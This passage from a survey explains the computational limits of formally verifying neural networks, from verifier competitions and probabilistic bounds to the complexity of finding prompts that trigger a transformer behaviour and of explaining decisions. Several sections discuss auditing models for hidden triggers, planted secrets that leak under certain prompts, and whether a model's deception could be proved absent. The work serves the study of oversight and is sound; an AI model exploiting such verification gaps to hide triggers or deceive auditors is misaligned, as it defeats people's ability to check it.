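The same problem affects other benchmarks, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. When tools disagree, a valid counterexample shows which is right, but if no tool finds one, a false proof goes unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Rounding adds uncertainty, since many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic while computers run networks with rounded numbers. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to support each "proved" result with a proof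 that another program can check.

### More processors and larger networks

Verification takes far more memory than running a network. In June 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread the memory load over several GPUs, and tested them on two GPUs.

The first technique splits each layer's calculations between the GPUs. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units and about 1.07 billion weights, it cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. This was by far the largest network in the paper, but the experiment only measured the memory needed to compute bounds and did not prove a safety property. The technique falls back on intervals for some hidden layers, and the resulting errors grow quickly with depth. The output bounds barely changed for a network with two layers of 256 units, but they moved by up to 5.6 with four layers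 and up to 792 with six.

The second technique stores the weights in pieces and assembles one layer at a time. It gives exactly the same bounds as running on a single GPU, and it reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to prove a property of an image classifier with about 95 megabytes of weights, but proving the same property on a single GPU took slightly less memory.

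The saving disappeared because weights take up little of the memory that branch and bound uses. The verifier also stores an adjustable slope for every unit in every case it is considering. For one network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Spreading the slopes over many GPUs is the obvious next step, but nobody has yet shown how much it would help.

Language models are much larger. The 7-billion-parameter model that Ctrl-G's hidden Markov model imitated is about 50 times the size of VGGNet-16 and about 90,000 times the size of the larger vision transformer. The largest open language models have around a trillion parameters. The vision transformers were also unusually simple, with only two or three layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how to carry guarantees about individual attention heads through models the size of BERT-tiny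 and GPT-2, which are small by current standards. Those guarantees also hold only in a small neighbourhood of a given input.

### Stability is not honesty

Most competition questions concern *local robustness*. The auditor takes one input x₀, such as a photograph of a cat, and asks whether the network gives the same answer for every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate. In the vision transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, so each colour value can change by at most one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A proof covers only x₀ and the inputs within ε of it, so each new photograph needs its own proof.

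Robustness is popular partly because it is easy to state mathematically. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that nobody can state mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. Robustness doesn't require such a definition, because it only compares the network's answers to similar inputs with each other. A model that gave the same false answer to a question and to every slight variation of it would therefore be provably robust.

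The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to a question about language. Its networks are classifiers that decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers generated variations of each sentence, used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains the results. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. In 61% of the boxes, the classifier gets at least one point wrong. But a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger model that produced the numbers.

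Whether a model ever deceives is a far broader question. A verifier would have to cover every possible conversation, not just inputs close to a single one. The output would be a long text instead of a single label, and the auditor would need a formula that distinguishes deception from honest error. If a neural judge supplied that formula, the proof would only establish how the judge classifies the model's outputs.

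Verifiers can cover every possible input when only a few numbers vary. The cersyve benchmark tests whether small control systems stay safe in every state within their operating range, where a state consists of two to six numbers. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

### What share of inputs violates the property?

A counterexample shows that a network can fail but not how often it does. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the *violation rate* as the share of inputs that violate a property. The paper limits each input to a fixed number of decimal places so that the number of inputs is finite.

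Counting exactly how many inputs make a network violate a property is #P-complete, as it is for networks that accept only 0s and 1s. The proof uses the standard hardness argument for verification, which turns a logical formula into a network, and shows that each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input.

Their exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains any input that violates the property and any that satisfies it. If it contains both, the algorithm halves the region and checks each half in the same way. It stops when every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe pieces. In their example, a small network has two inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and it violates the property at 8,951 of the 10,201 points (87.7%).

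The exact method soon becomes infeasible as networks grow. A faster version shrinks the region through a series of random choices until an exact count is possible, then scales the result back up. It gives a lower limit on the violation rate that is correct with high probability.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents an algorithm that computes guaranteed limits on the probability that a network violates a property, instead of the exact probability. The algorithm divides the inputs into boxes and bounds the network's output on each. The total probability of the boxes that certainly violate the property is the lower limit. Adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives the upper limit.

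The two-unit network from earlier shows how this works. Suppose both inputs are uniformly random, and the auditor wants the probability that g exceeds 1. Divide the inputs into 16 equal squares:

- In the eight squares where x₁ is at most 0, g never exceeds 1.
- In the four squares where x₁ is at least 0.5, g always exceeds 1, apart from a few points on the edges that have probability zero.
- The bounds leave the other four squares undecided.

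The probability is therefore between 25% and 50%. Splitting the undecided squares further narrows the range towards the true value, 31.25%.

Such limits can also settle questions about fairness. A common test requires a disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least 0.8 times an advantaged group's. If the algorithm shows that the first rate is between 30% and 32% and the second between 35% and 36%, the ratio is at least 30 ÷ 36, or about 0.83, and the network provably passes.

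On a set of robustness questions about ACAS Xu, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. It took less than a minute on fairness questions that another tool had failed to solve in 15 minutes. Its limits on the probability of a violation cannot be wrong by chance, unlike a confidence interval from sampling. It could also do better than sampling on rare failures. Once it isolates a box of violating inputs with a total probability of one in ten million, the lower limit rises by that amount, whereas a sampler would need about 30 million runs to have a 95% chance of hitting the box.

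The method suits networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs produces 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image would produce more than 10⁹²⁴. The auditor also needs an input distribution that gives the probability of any box, and nobody has such a distribution for the prompts people send to a chatbot.

### Can formal guarantees scale to advanced AI?

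Researchers disagree about whether guarantees of this kind could ever cover advanced AI systems. The field's record gives some grounds for optimism. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu questions, some runs took days and others never finished. Three tools can now answer each of the 186 questions within two minutes. AI may also speed up the work, as Vibecheck's second place suggests. A proof is valid no matter who or what found it, so people could let a powerful AI system search for proofs and check them with a small program they trust.

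Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this has made them less accurate. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses image classifiers that researchers trained this way for the CIFAR-10 dataset. When each colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255, one network classifies 84% of test images correctly and provably keeps the right answer for 66%. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for the corresponding network are 57% and 35%. A company is unlikely to accept such a loss of accuracy in its main product. Even on these networks, α,β-CROWN left up to 14% of questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

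The sceptical case also rests on how the required time and memory grow. Bounds get looser with each layer, every undecided unit can double the number of cases, and each case takes memory. Soltanalian's theorem makes it very unlikely that any exact verifier is fast on all networks, even slightly noisy ones. A verifier could still be fast on the networks people train, so the computational argument is serious but not decisive.

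The problem of specification is harder to solve, because a faster verifier doesn't help. Engineers can write "the aircraft turns away" as a condition on a few numbers, but they have no comparable formula for "the assistant is honest". One response is to leave the large model unverified and prove something about a small component around it. For example, safeNLP's designers suggest using verified classifiers to filter what reaches a larger system. The guarantee then covers only which inputs the filter blocks within the boxes the verifier has checked, so the larger model could still mislead a user whose message gets through.

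## Can a property be checked over all prompts of a transformer?

A ReLU network takes a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, can in principle read a text of any length. To find out whether any prompt triggers a behaviour, an auditor could try every prompt of one token, then of two tokens, and so on. The auditor will eventually find a trigger if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends unless the auditor knows a length at which it is safe to stop. The difficulty therefore depends mainly on how long the shortest trigger can be, which depends on the transformer's attention and the precision of its arithmetic.

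### Prompts of limited length

If the auditor considers only prompts of up to n tokens and the model always picks its most probable token, anyone can check a proposed trigger by running the model on it once. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that deciding whether a trigger exists is NP-complete for transformers that read a text and accept or reject it. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) proves that certifying that no prompt makes a model leak a secret is coNP-complete.

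These results give the running time in terms of n, the limit on prompt length. A limit of a million tokens takes only seven digits to write, so the prompts can be exponentially longer than the question. When the running time is measured against the length of the question instead, the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP is provably larger than NP, so this version has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP.

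A complete check is possible when the set of prompts is small. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in versions of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and ran all 4,096 prompts that a template with four slots and eight options per slot could produce. Of 48 combinations of a secret and a model, 30 leaked on at least one prompt. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in about 41% of those 30 cases, mostly because 13 of the 30 leaked on seven prompts or fewer. If only one prompt leaks, an auditor has to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it. The complete check also doesn't cover prompts outside the template. A separate search with other prompts recovered a secret from a model that had not leaked it on any of the 4,096 prompts when they were run one at a time.

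### A transformer that checks a counter

If prompts can be any length, whether a property can be checked depends partly on how the transformer's attention works. At each position in a text, an attention head scores the positions it can attend to and combines information from them according to the scores. Most language models use softmax attention, a weighted average in which the weights grow exponentially with the scores. Theorists often study a simpler version, *unique hard attention*, which copies information from the highest-scoring position only. If several positions tie, it uses either the leftmost or the rightmost.

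Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin prove in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether a transformer with unique hard attention and fixed precision accepts at least one text. Fixed precision means that every number has the same limited number of bits, however long the text is. "Accepts" can stand for any behaviour that shows in the output at the last token.

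Their main example is a transformer that accepts a text only if it counts from 0 to 15 in binary:

0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 c # … # 1111 b #

Each block contains four bits, a letter and a separator. The letters must also follow a rule about neighbours, for example that a and c can only stand next to b. The transformer checks the text as follows:

1. At each separator, attention picks the rightmost earlier separator, which marks the end of the previous block.
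2. ReLU units compare the bits of the two blocks. The new number is one more than the old one if the last 0 has become a 1, all the 1s after it have become 0s, and the other bits are unchanged.
3. At each letter, attention picks the previous letter, and ReLU units check that the two may be neighbours.
4. The first block must contain 0000 and the last 1111.

Any accepted text has 16 blocks of six tokens, or 96 tokens in total. Adding a bit makes the network only slightly larger but doubles the number of blocks. With 14 bits, the text has 262,144 tokens, which fills a 256k context window. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives this window size as an example of a real limit.

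### Why the shortest trigger can be doubly exponential

The text can also describe a table by running through the counter many times. Each run is a row, and the counter gives each block's column number. Attention can find the block directly above because it is the most recent earlier block with the same column number, so the transformer can check rules about vertical neighbours as well as horizontal ones.

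Such rules are enough to check arithmetic. If the symbol in each block stands for a binary digit and a carry, a row with 2ᴺ blocks represents a number with 2ᴺ digits. The transformer checks that the first row is all zeros, each later row is one more than the row above, and the last row is all ones. The shortest accepted text then has 2 to the power 2ᴺ rows.

| Bits in the column number (N) | Blocks per row | Rows | Tokens in the shortest accepted text |
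|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 10,240 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 9.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 6 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 9.4 × 10²¹ |
| 8 | 256 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3 × 10⁸⁰ |

The transformer doesn't need to store the large number, because the prompt contains it and each check involves only two blocks. Bergsträßer and colleagues use the same idea to let each row record a computer's memory at one step of a program. The transformer accepts only texts that are complete, correct logs of a successful run. Deciding whether it accepts at least one text is therefore as hard as deciding whether a program with an exponential amount of memory succeeds, which makes the problem EXPSPACE-hard.

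For the other direction, the proof translates the transformer into a formula of temporal logic, a language for statements such as "every b comes directly after an a". The formula is at most exponentially larger than the transformer, and a known algorithm can check whether some text satisfies the formula, using memory polynomial in the formula's size.

Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete too, so an auditor checking whether a compressed model matches the original on every prompt faces the same difficulty. These results don't depend on P ≠ NP either, because EXPSPACE is provably larger than P. The auditor could convert each transformer into a finite automaton, for which both questions are easy, but the automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

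### Attention that finds only the first match

The table construction needs attention that finds the most recent match. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties to the left, attention finds the first match. The first match is always a block in the table's top row, so the transformer cannot compare each row with the one above it. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the problem is in NEXP under this restriction, because a transformer that accepts some text must accept one of at most exponential length.

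This milder case is closer to real models. According to *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025), softmax transformers with finite precision can recognise the same sets of texts as transformers with leftmost hard attention, while those with rightmost hard attention can recognise more. This equivalence doesn't account for network size, so it doesn't establish the NEXP bound for softmax transformers. But Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange had already proved such a bound directly for softmax transformers with fixed precision whose position codes repeat after some period. With these transformers, an auditor can always cut a stretch of text from a long enough prompt without changing the output. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange also proved that the problem is NEXP-hard if the position codes can be arbitrary, which was the strongest hardness result for fixed precision before the EXPSPACE one.

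Exponentially long triggers may still have short descriptions, such as "the letter a, a billion times". *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP₊, a small programming language that can express exactly what fixed-precision transformers can. It proves that if a C-RASP₊ program accepts at least one text, it accepts one whose description in this repeat notation has a length at most polynomial in the program's length. A verifier could therefore search exponentially many descriptions instead of doubly exponentially many prompts, though that is still far too many to try one by one.

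### Triggers with no computable limit

With fixed precision, a transformer can't count exactly in very long texts, because a single token's share rounds to zero. If the number of bits can grow with the length of the text, even slowly, the verification problem becomes *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every transformer, however much time and memory it has. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Counting Power of Transformers* for softmax attention and for average-hard attention, which averages over all positions that share the top score. The problem is undecidable even for transformers with only two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens.

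The proof uses attention to multiply. Suppose a prompt contains x copies of the letter a and y copies of b, followed by an end marker, and we want the transformer to accept if x² = 2y² + 1. For example, if x = 3 and y = 2, the prompt has six tokens, including the end marker.

1. The first layer gives every position the same weight, so it computes the share of each token: 3/6 for a, 2/6 for b and 1/6 for the end marker.
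2. ReLU units keep the value 3/6 at every a and replace it with 0 everywhere else.
3. The second layer averages the result over all six tokens, which gives 3 · (3/6) ÷ 6 = 9/36, or x² divided by the square of the length. In the same way it computes 4/36 for b and 1/36 for the end marker.
4. The output units check that 9/36 − 2 · 4/36 − 1/36 = 0, and the transformer accepts.

A small change to the equation can make the shortest trigger much longer. For x² = 61y² + 1, the smallest solution with at least one b is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so the shortest trigger that contains a b has almost two billion tokens.

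Transformers of this kind can check any polynomial equation, since adding variables turns it into a system of quadratic equations. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich settled Hilbert's tenth problem by completing the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A general verifier for these transformers could decide this, so it cannot exist. The undecidability result does not hold for transformers with only one attention layer.

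*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that two layers are again enough for undecidability, even if only the attention calculation has the extra precision and all other numbers have a fixed number of bits. The length of the shortest trigger can therefore grow faster than any computable function of the network's size, so the auditor has no formula for when to stop searching.

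### Unlimited chain of thought

The transformers above answer as soon as they have read the text. A model that writes a chain of thought first can use its own text as memory. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete*, prove that softmax transformers with unlimited chain of thought can carry out any computation that a computer program can. Earlier proofs needed hard attention. The transformer simulates a counter machine, a simple computer that can run any program even though it can only raise and lower a few counters and test whether they are zero. Each token in the chain of thought records one step, and the transformer works out a counter's value by counting the steps that raised or lowered it. To handle arbitrary input texts, its attention must also depend on the distance between tokens.

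As with recurrent networks, no algorithm can decide for every such model and prompt whether the model ever finishes its reasoning, because the halting problem is undecidable. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of a program's input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether the program ever reveals the password.

Without chain of thought, the auditor could check a single prompt by running the model. With unlimited chain of thought, a run that hasn't revealed the password after a million steps might still reveal it later. Studying only one model doesn't help in general, because a single transformer can simulate a universal program, which runs whatever program the prompt contains. No algorithm can decide, for every prompt, whether that transformer will reveal the password.

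Low precision is not much of a restriction here. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows how softmax transformers can simulate a program for up to any chosen number of steps, T. If the transformer computes its attention weights exactly, the number of exponent bits needed elsewhere grows only with log log log T. For T = 2²⁵⁶, this expression equals 3 in base 2.

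| Assumptions | Shortest trigger | Does a trigger exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts of up to n tokens, no chain of thought | at most n tokens | NP-complete |
| Any length, fixed precision, leftmost hard attention | at most exponential | in NEXP |
| Any length, fixed precision, softmax, periodic position codes | at most exponential | in NEXP |
| Any length, fixed precision, rightmost hard attention | can be doubly exponential | EXPSPACE-complete |
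| Any length, precision grows with length, two softmax layers | no computable limit | undecidable |
| Unlimited chain of thought | no computable limit | undecidable |

### Does this apply to deployed models?

Deployed models have a fixed context window and fixed precision, so undecidability does not strictly apply to them. There are finitely many prompts, and the chain of thought has to stop when the window is full. In theory, the auditor could run every prompt and check the results. However, with GPT-2's vocabulary and a window of 262,144 tokens, the number of prompts has about 1.2 million digits. Some systems summarise their earlier text and carry on, in which case the window limits the model's memory but not how long it can run.

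I think the NP-complete case at the top of the table matters most in practice, because an auditor who wants a guarantee has to state a limit on length anyway.

 

Small instances can still be checked in practice. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for C-RASP, a larger relative of C-RASP₊ for which the general problem is undecidable. The verifier translates each program into a form that existing model checkers can analyse. On benchmarks such as recognising balanced brackets, finding a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total. But these programs have only a few lines, and the known translations from transformers into C-RASP cover only idealised models. Bollig notes that researchers have so far paid little attention to verifying transformers.

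As with ReLU networks, rounding can undermine a proof here. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, point out that when a computer rounds after every operation, the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. This may be why Feng and Stiller got different results when they ran their 4,096 prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time. The verdict changed for 342 combinations of prompt, secret and model, and one model that had passed the complete check now leaked.

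If a program can recognise a behaviour in a model's output, a trusted filter can prevent that behaviour for every prompt without any analysis of the model. For example, the filter can replace each reply that it recognises as a leak with a fixed safe one. Leaks that it doesn't recognise can still get through.

### Transformers that cannot encode large counters

The EXPSPACE-hardness proof relies on transformers that encode large counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues therefore suggest looking for subclasses of transformers that cannot encode such counters, since these may be easier to verify. They describe the evidence as mixed on whether training produces compact transformers that encode large counters.

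Feng and Stiller found one subclass of transformers for which the check is tractable when prompt length is limited. In all layers but the last, attention covers only a short window of neighbouring tokens. The last layer has a single head that covers the whole prompt, and the model gives one of two answers. The head computes a weighted average A ÷ B, where A and B are sums over the positions. The model gives the unwanted answer if c + A ÷ B > 0, where c is a constant. Because B is positive, this is the same as c · B + A > 0. The left-hand side is a sum in which each term depends on only a few neighbouring tokens. A program can find its maximum over all prompts by going through the positions in order and storing the largest total for each possible run of recent tokens.

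The time is polynomial if the vocabulary is fixed and the windows are short enough, but in practice it depends heavily on the size of the vocabulary. If each term depends on five tokens, there are about 24 million combinations for an alphabet of 30 characters and 3 × 10²³ for GPT-2's vocabulary. The subclass is also narrow. Certification is coNP-complete again with two layers that cover the whole prompt, even with one head per layer, and large language models typically have dozens of layers with many heads each.

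## Is it easier to ask why a model behaved as it did?

An auditor who cannot check every input can instead ask about a single decision, such as why the model rejected an applicant or refused a request. The auditor already has the input and output for that decision, but most explanations also make a claim about inputs the auditor has not seen.

### Three explanations of a rejected loan application

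Suppose a classifier scores loan applicants on four yes-or-no features. It gives 4 points for a steady income, 3 for low debt, 2 for owning a home and 1 for a long credit history, and it approves anyone with at least 6 points. One applicant has a steady income and a long history but high debt and no home. The total is 5, so the classifier rejects the application. Barceló and colleagues define three queries that explain such a decision:

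- The *minimum change* is the smallest number of features that would have to change to flip the decision. Here it is one, because with low debt the applicant would have 8 points.
- A *sufficient reason* is a set of the applicant's features that fixes the decision, whatever the values of the others. High debt and no home form a sufficient reason, since the other two features add up to at most 5 points. No single feature is enough.
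- *Counting completions* means fixing some features and counting the settings of the rest that lead to a given decision. Of the eight possible applicants with high debt, the classifier rejects six.

The loan classifier is a perceptron. The table compares perceptrons with decision diagrams and ReLU networks, and adds the simpler task of checking a proposed sufficient reason.

| Query | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
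|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these features fix the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k features that fixes the decision? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions does the model accept? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a ReLU network, searching for a small sufficient reason has the same pattern as searching for a universal backdoor trigger. The goal is to find a small set of features that keeps the decision the same for every setting of the rest. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that this search is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

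### Which model is more interpretable?

People often describe both decision trees and linear models as interpretable, but the last two rows of the table rank them in opposite orders.

To find the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron's rejection, the auditor ranks the features by how many points the applicant would gain from changing each one, then fixes them in that order until approval is impossible. In the example, the auditor fixes debt first and then the home. A decision tree has no such ranking. Each path to an approving leaf requires certain feature values, and fixing a feature on which the applicant has a different value blocks that path. The auditor needs the smallest set of features that blocks every approving path, and Barceló and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-complete.

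Counting the inputs that a model accepts is easier for the tree than for the perceptron, because the tree's leaves divide the inputs into separate groups and a program can add up the sizes of the accepted ones. The perceptron has no such groups, but counting is hard for it only when its weights have many digits. If the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, a program can go through the features one by one and record how many combinations reach each total. With 1,000 features and weights of up to 100, this takes about 100 million steps. Even for longer weights, an efficient algorithm can approximate the count to within any chosen relative error. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for ReLU networks.

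Neither of these two classes is simply more interpretable than the other. ReLU networks are at least as hard as the other two classes in every row, which supports the common view that they are less interpretable. Finding the minimum change is also harder for ReLU networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, if the weights are short and a relative of the W-hierarchy is strict. But Barceló and colleagues don't claim that complexity measures how well people understand an explanation. A program might quickly find a sufficient reason with 300 features, but a rejected applicant would learn very little from it.

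### Explaining every decision at once

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) also considers *global* sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that fix the decision for every input. For linear models, finding the smallest global sufficient reason is harder than finding the smallest local one, but for decision trees and neural networks it is easier.

The global task can be easier because there is only one smallest set of features to find. If two inputs differ in only one feature and get different decisions, every global sufficient reason must include that feature. The features with such a pair are also enough together, so they form the smallest set, and a program can find it by testing the features one at a time. In a tree, each test compares pairs of leaves and takes polynomial time. For a neural network, a list of k + 1 such pairs, each for a different feature,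 is short evidence that k features are not enough. The question of whether k features are enough is therefore in coNP and probably easier than the local one.

For a perceptron, a feature matters if the other weights can add up to a total just far enough below the threshold for that feature to change the outcome. Checking whether they can is computationally hard. In the loan example, a long credit history is worth only one point, but it decides the outcome for a homeowner with low debt and no steady income. All four features matter globally, although two are enough to explain the rejection.

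Test data can make a feature look unnecessary when it isn't. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, examined a tree-based digit classifier that reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. Reproducing the predictions on all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion, takes 15 blocks. A program can establish this from the leaves of the tree without checking every image. For a general logic circuit, even checking whether one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete.

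### Explanations restricted to realistic inputs

Most of those 4.3 billion images look nothing like a digit, and an auditor may not care what the classifier does with them. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies explanations that use a second model, a detector, to decide which inputs are realistic. A sufficient reason then only has to guarantee the same decision for completions that the detector accepts.

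This makes explanations more relevant but can make them much harder to compute, because the auditor must also reason about the detector. Suppose a small decision tree tells images of 0 from images of 1. Without a detector, a program can find a sufficient reason with no superfluous pixels in polynomial time. But recognising all realistic images of 0 and 1 may require a neural network, and with such a detector the same task is NP-hard. To confirm the reason, the auditor has to check that no image that shares those pixels is accepted by the detector but classified differently by the tree, which is an existence question about a neural network.

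The restriction can also create a choice between explanations. In an example from Simas, a controller has two hazard sensors. If the sensors can only read "both off" or "both on", either reading alone determines the controller's action. If all four combinations are possible, it takes both readings to determine the action. For models written as compact logic circuits, choosing a small enough set of inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when some combinations cannot occur.

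### Shapley values

Many explanation tools give each feature a score instead of selecting a set. The most studied score is the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of how players in a game should share a payoff. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest vary at random. The Shapley value of feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

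with the sum running over all sets S that don't contain i. It is the average change in the output when the applicant's value for i becomes known, over all orders in which the features could become known.

In the loan example, let 1 mean approval and 0 mean rejection, and suppose each unknown feature is equally likely to be yes or no. The classifier approves 7 of the 16 possible applicants.

| Feature | Shapley value |
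|---|---|
| Steady income | +0.18 |
| High debt | −0.32 |
| No home | −0.32 |
| Long credit history | +0.02 |

Debt and home get the same score, although one is worth 3 points and the other 2, because swapping their values never changes a decision. The scores add up to −0.44, the difference between this applicant's output of 0 and the average of 7/16.

This last property always holds, and it shows why Shapley values can be hard to compute. All the scores and the output together give the average output, and for a yes-or-no classifier with random inputs, finding that average amounts to counting the inputs it accepts. Counting those inputs is #P-complete for perceptrons, so their Shapley values are hard to compute. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) finds a similar equivalence with averages for other attribution scores, though some may be easier to compute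 than the average.

The threshold causes the difficulty. If the loan model output the total instead of a decision, each feature's Shapley value would be its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows the same contrast for ensembles of trees. Common versions of the Shapley value take polynomial time to compute when the ensemble adds up its trees' scores, even if a hidden Markov model describes the inputs, but are intractable when the trees vote. For neural networks, even the simplest version, which replaces each unknown feature with a fixed reference value, is intractable.

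The difficulty also depends on how unknown features are treated. If they vary independently of the known ones, as in the loan example, the scores are easy to compute for decision trees. It is more realistic to draw the unknown features from their distribution conditional on the known ones, but computing the scores for decision trees is then #P-hard when the inputs follow a hidden Markov model. Each subset S has its own denominator, the probability of the known values, so the sum over subsets no longer breaks into simple parts. Changing what the scores measure can also make them harder to compute. According to *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), the Shapley value of a whole database column is #P-hard to compute even for a linear model.

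In *binarised* networks, where every weight and activation is +1 or −1, the difficulty of computing Shapley values depends more on width than on depth. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proves that computing them is hard even with one hidden layer, but takes polynomial time if the width is fixed. The time grows like R^W, where W is the width and R is the largest number of matching inputs that any neuron needs to switch on. With R = 10, R^W is 100,000 for a width of 5 and 10¹⁰⁰ for a width of 100.

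For an ordinary network, the direct method evaluates all 2ⁿ subsets of n features, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as generally infeasible above 20 features. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) adapts branch and bound to avoid this. The algorithm bounds the network's output over many subsets at once, such as all those that include debt and exclude income.

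Direct enumeration ran out of memory above 2²⁰ subsets, while the new algorithm found exact values for a dataset with 2²⁵ subsets in about five minutes. For a digit image divided into an 8 × 8 grid, it handled 2⁶⁴ subsets in 34 seconds because the network's output was the same for many of them. But for three datasets with fewer than 60 features, it could not even find tight bounds. The number of features therefore does not reliably predict whether the algorithm can compute exact values.

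### Finding circuits inside a network

Explanations based on features treat the network as a single function. An auditor can instead look for the subnetwork of neurons responsible for a behaviour. Researchers call this a *circuit*, a term unrelated to probabilistic circuits. A *sufficient* circuit reproduces the network's output when every neuron outside it is set to zero.

Adolfi and colleagues classify many queries of this kind for fully connected ReLU networks, which also form part of every standard transformer.

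| Query | For one known input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Are there k neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
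| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot lose | polynomial | open |
| Which neurons respond to one set of examples but not another? | polynomial | open |

An auditor with access to the internals therefore still faces the difficulty. Finding the smallest circuit requires searching through subsets of neurons, and a network usually has far more neurons than a loan application has features. The search is hard even in shallow networks. Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't make it easy either, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, unless P equals NP.

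Some of these queries are still practical. The fourth is manageable if the given set is small, because a set of 20 neurons has only about a million subsets to try. The NP-complete queries can be translated efficiently into logical formulas, so auditors can use SAT solvers on them. The query about a sufficient circuit for every input probably can't be translated efficiently in this way.

The tractable query in the fifth row is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which may contain many unnecessary neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that has two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. In order, the components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, "exactly one of x₁ and x₂", the same again, and a constant "no". The network outputs "yes" if an odd number of components output "yes", so its output always equals x₂.

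| Kind of circuit | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | there is a component it cannot lose | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | it cannot lose any single component | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | it cannot lose any group of components | 2, 4 |
| Smallest | no sufficient circuit has fewer components | 1 |

The locally minimal circuit still works if components 2 and 3 are removed together, but it looks as small as possible because removing any one component breaks it. The subset-minimal circuit could also mislead an auditor, because it computes x₂ indirectly while component 1 does so directly.

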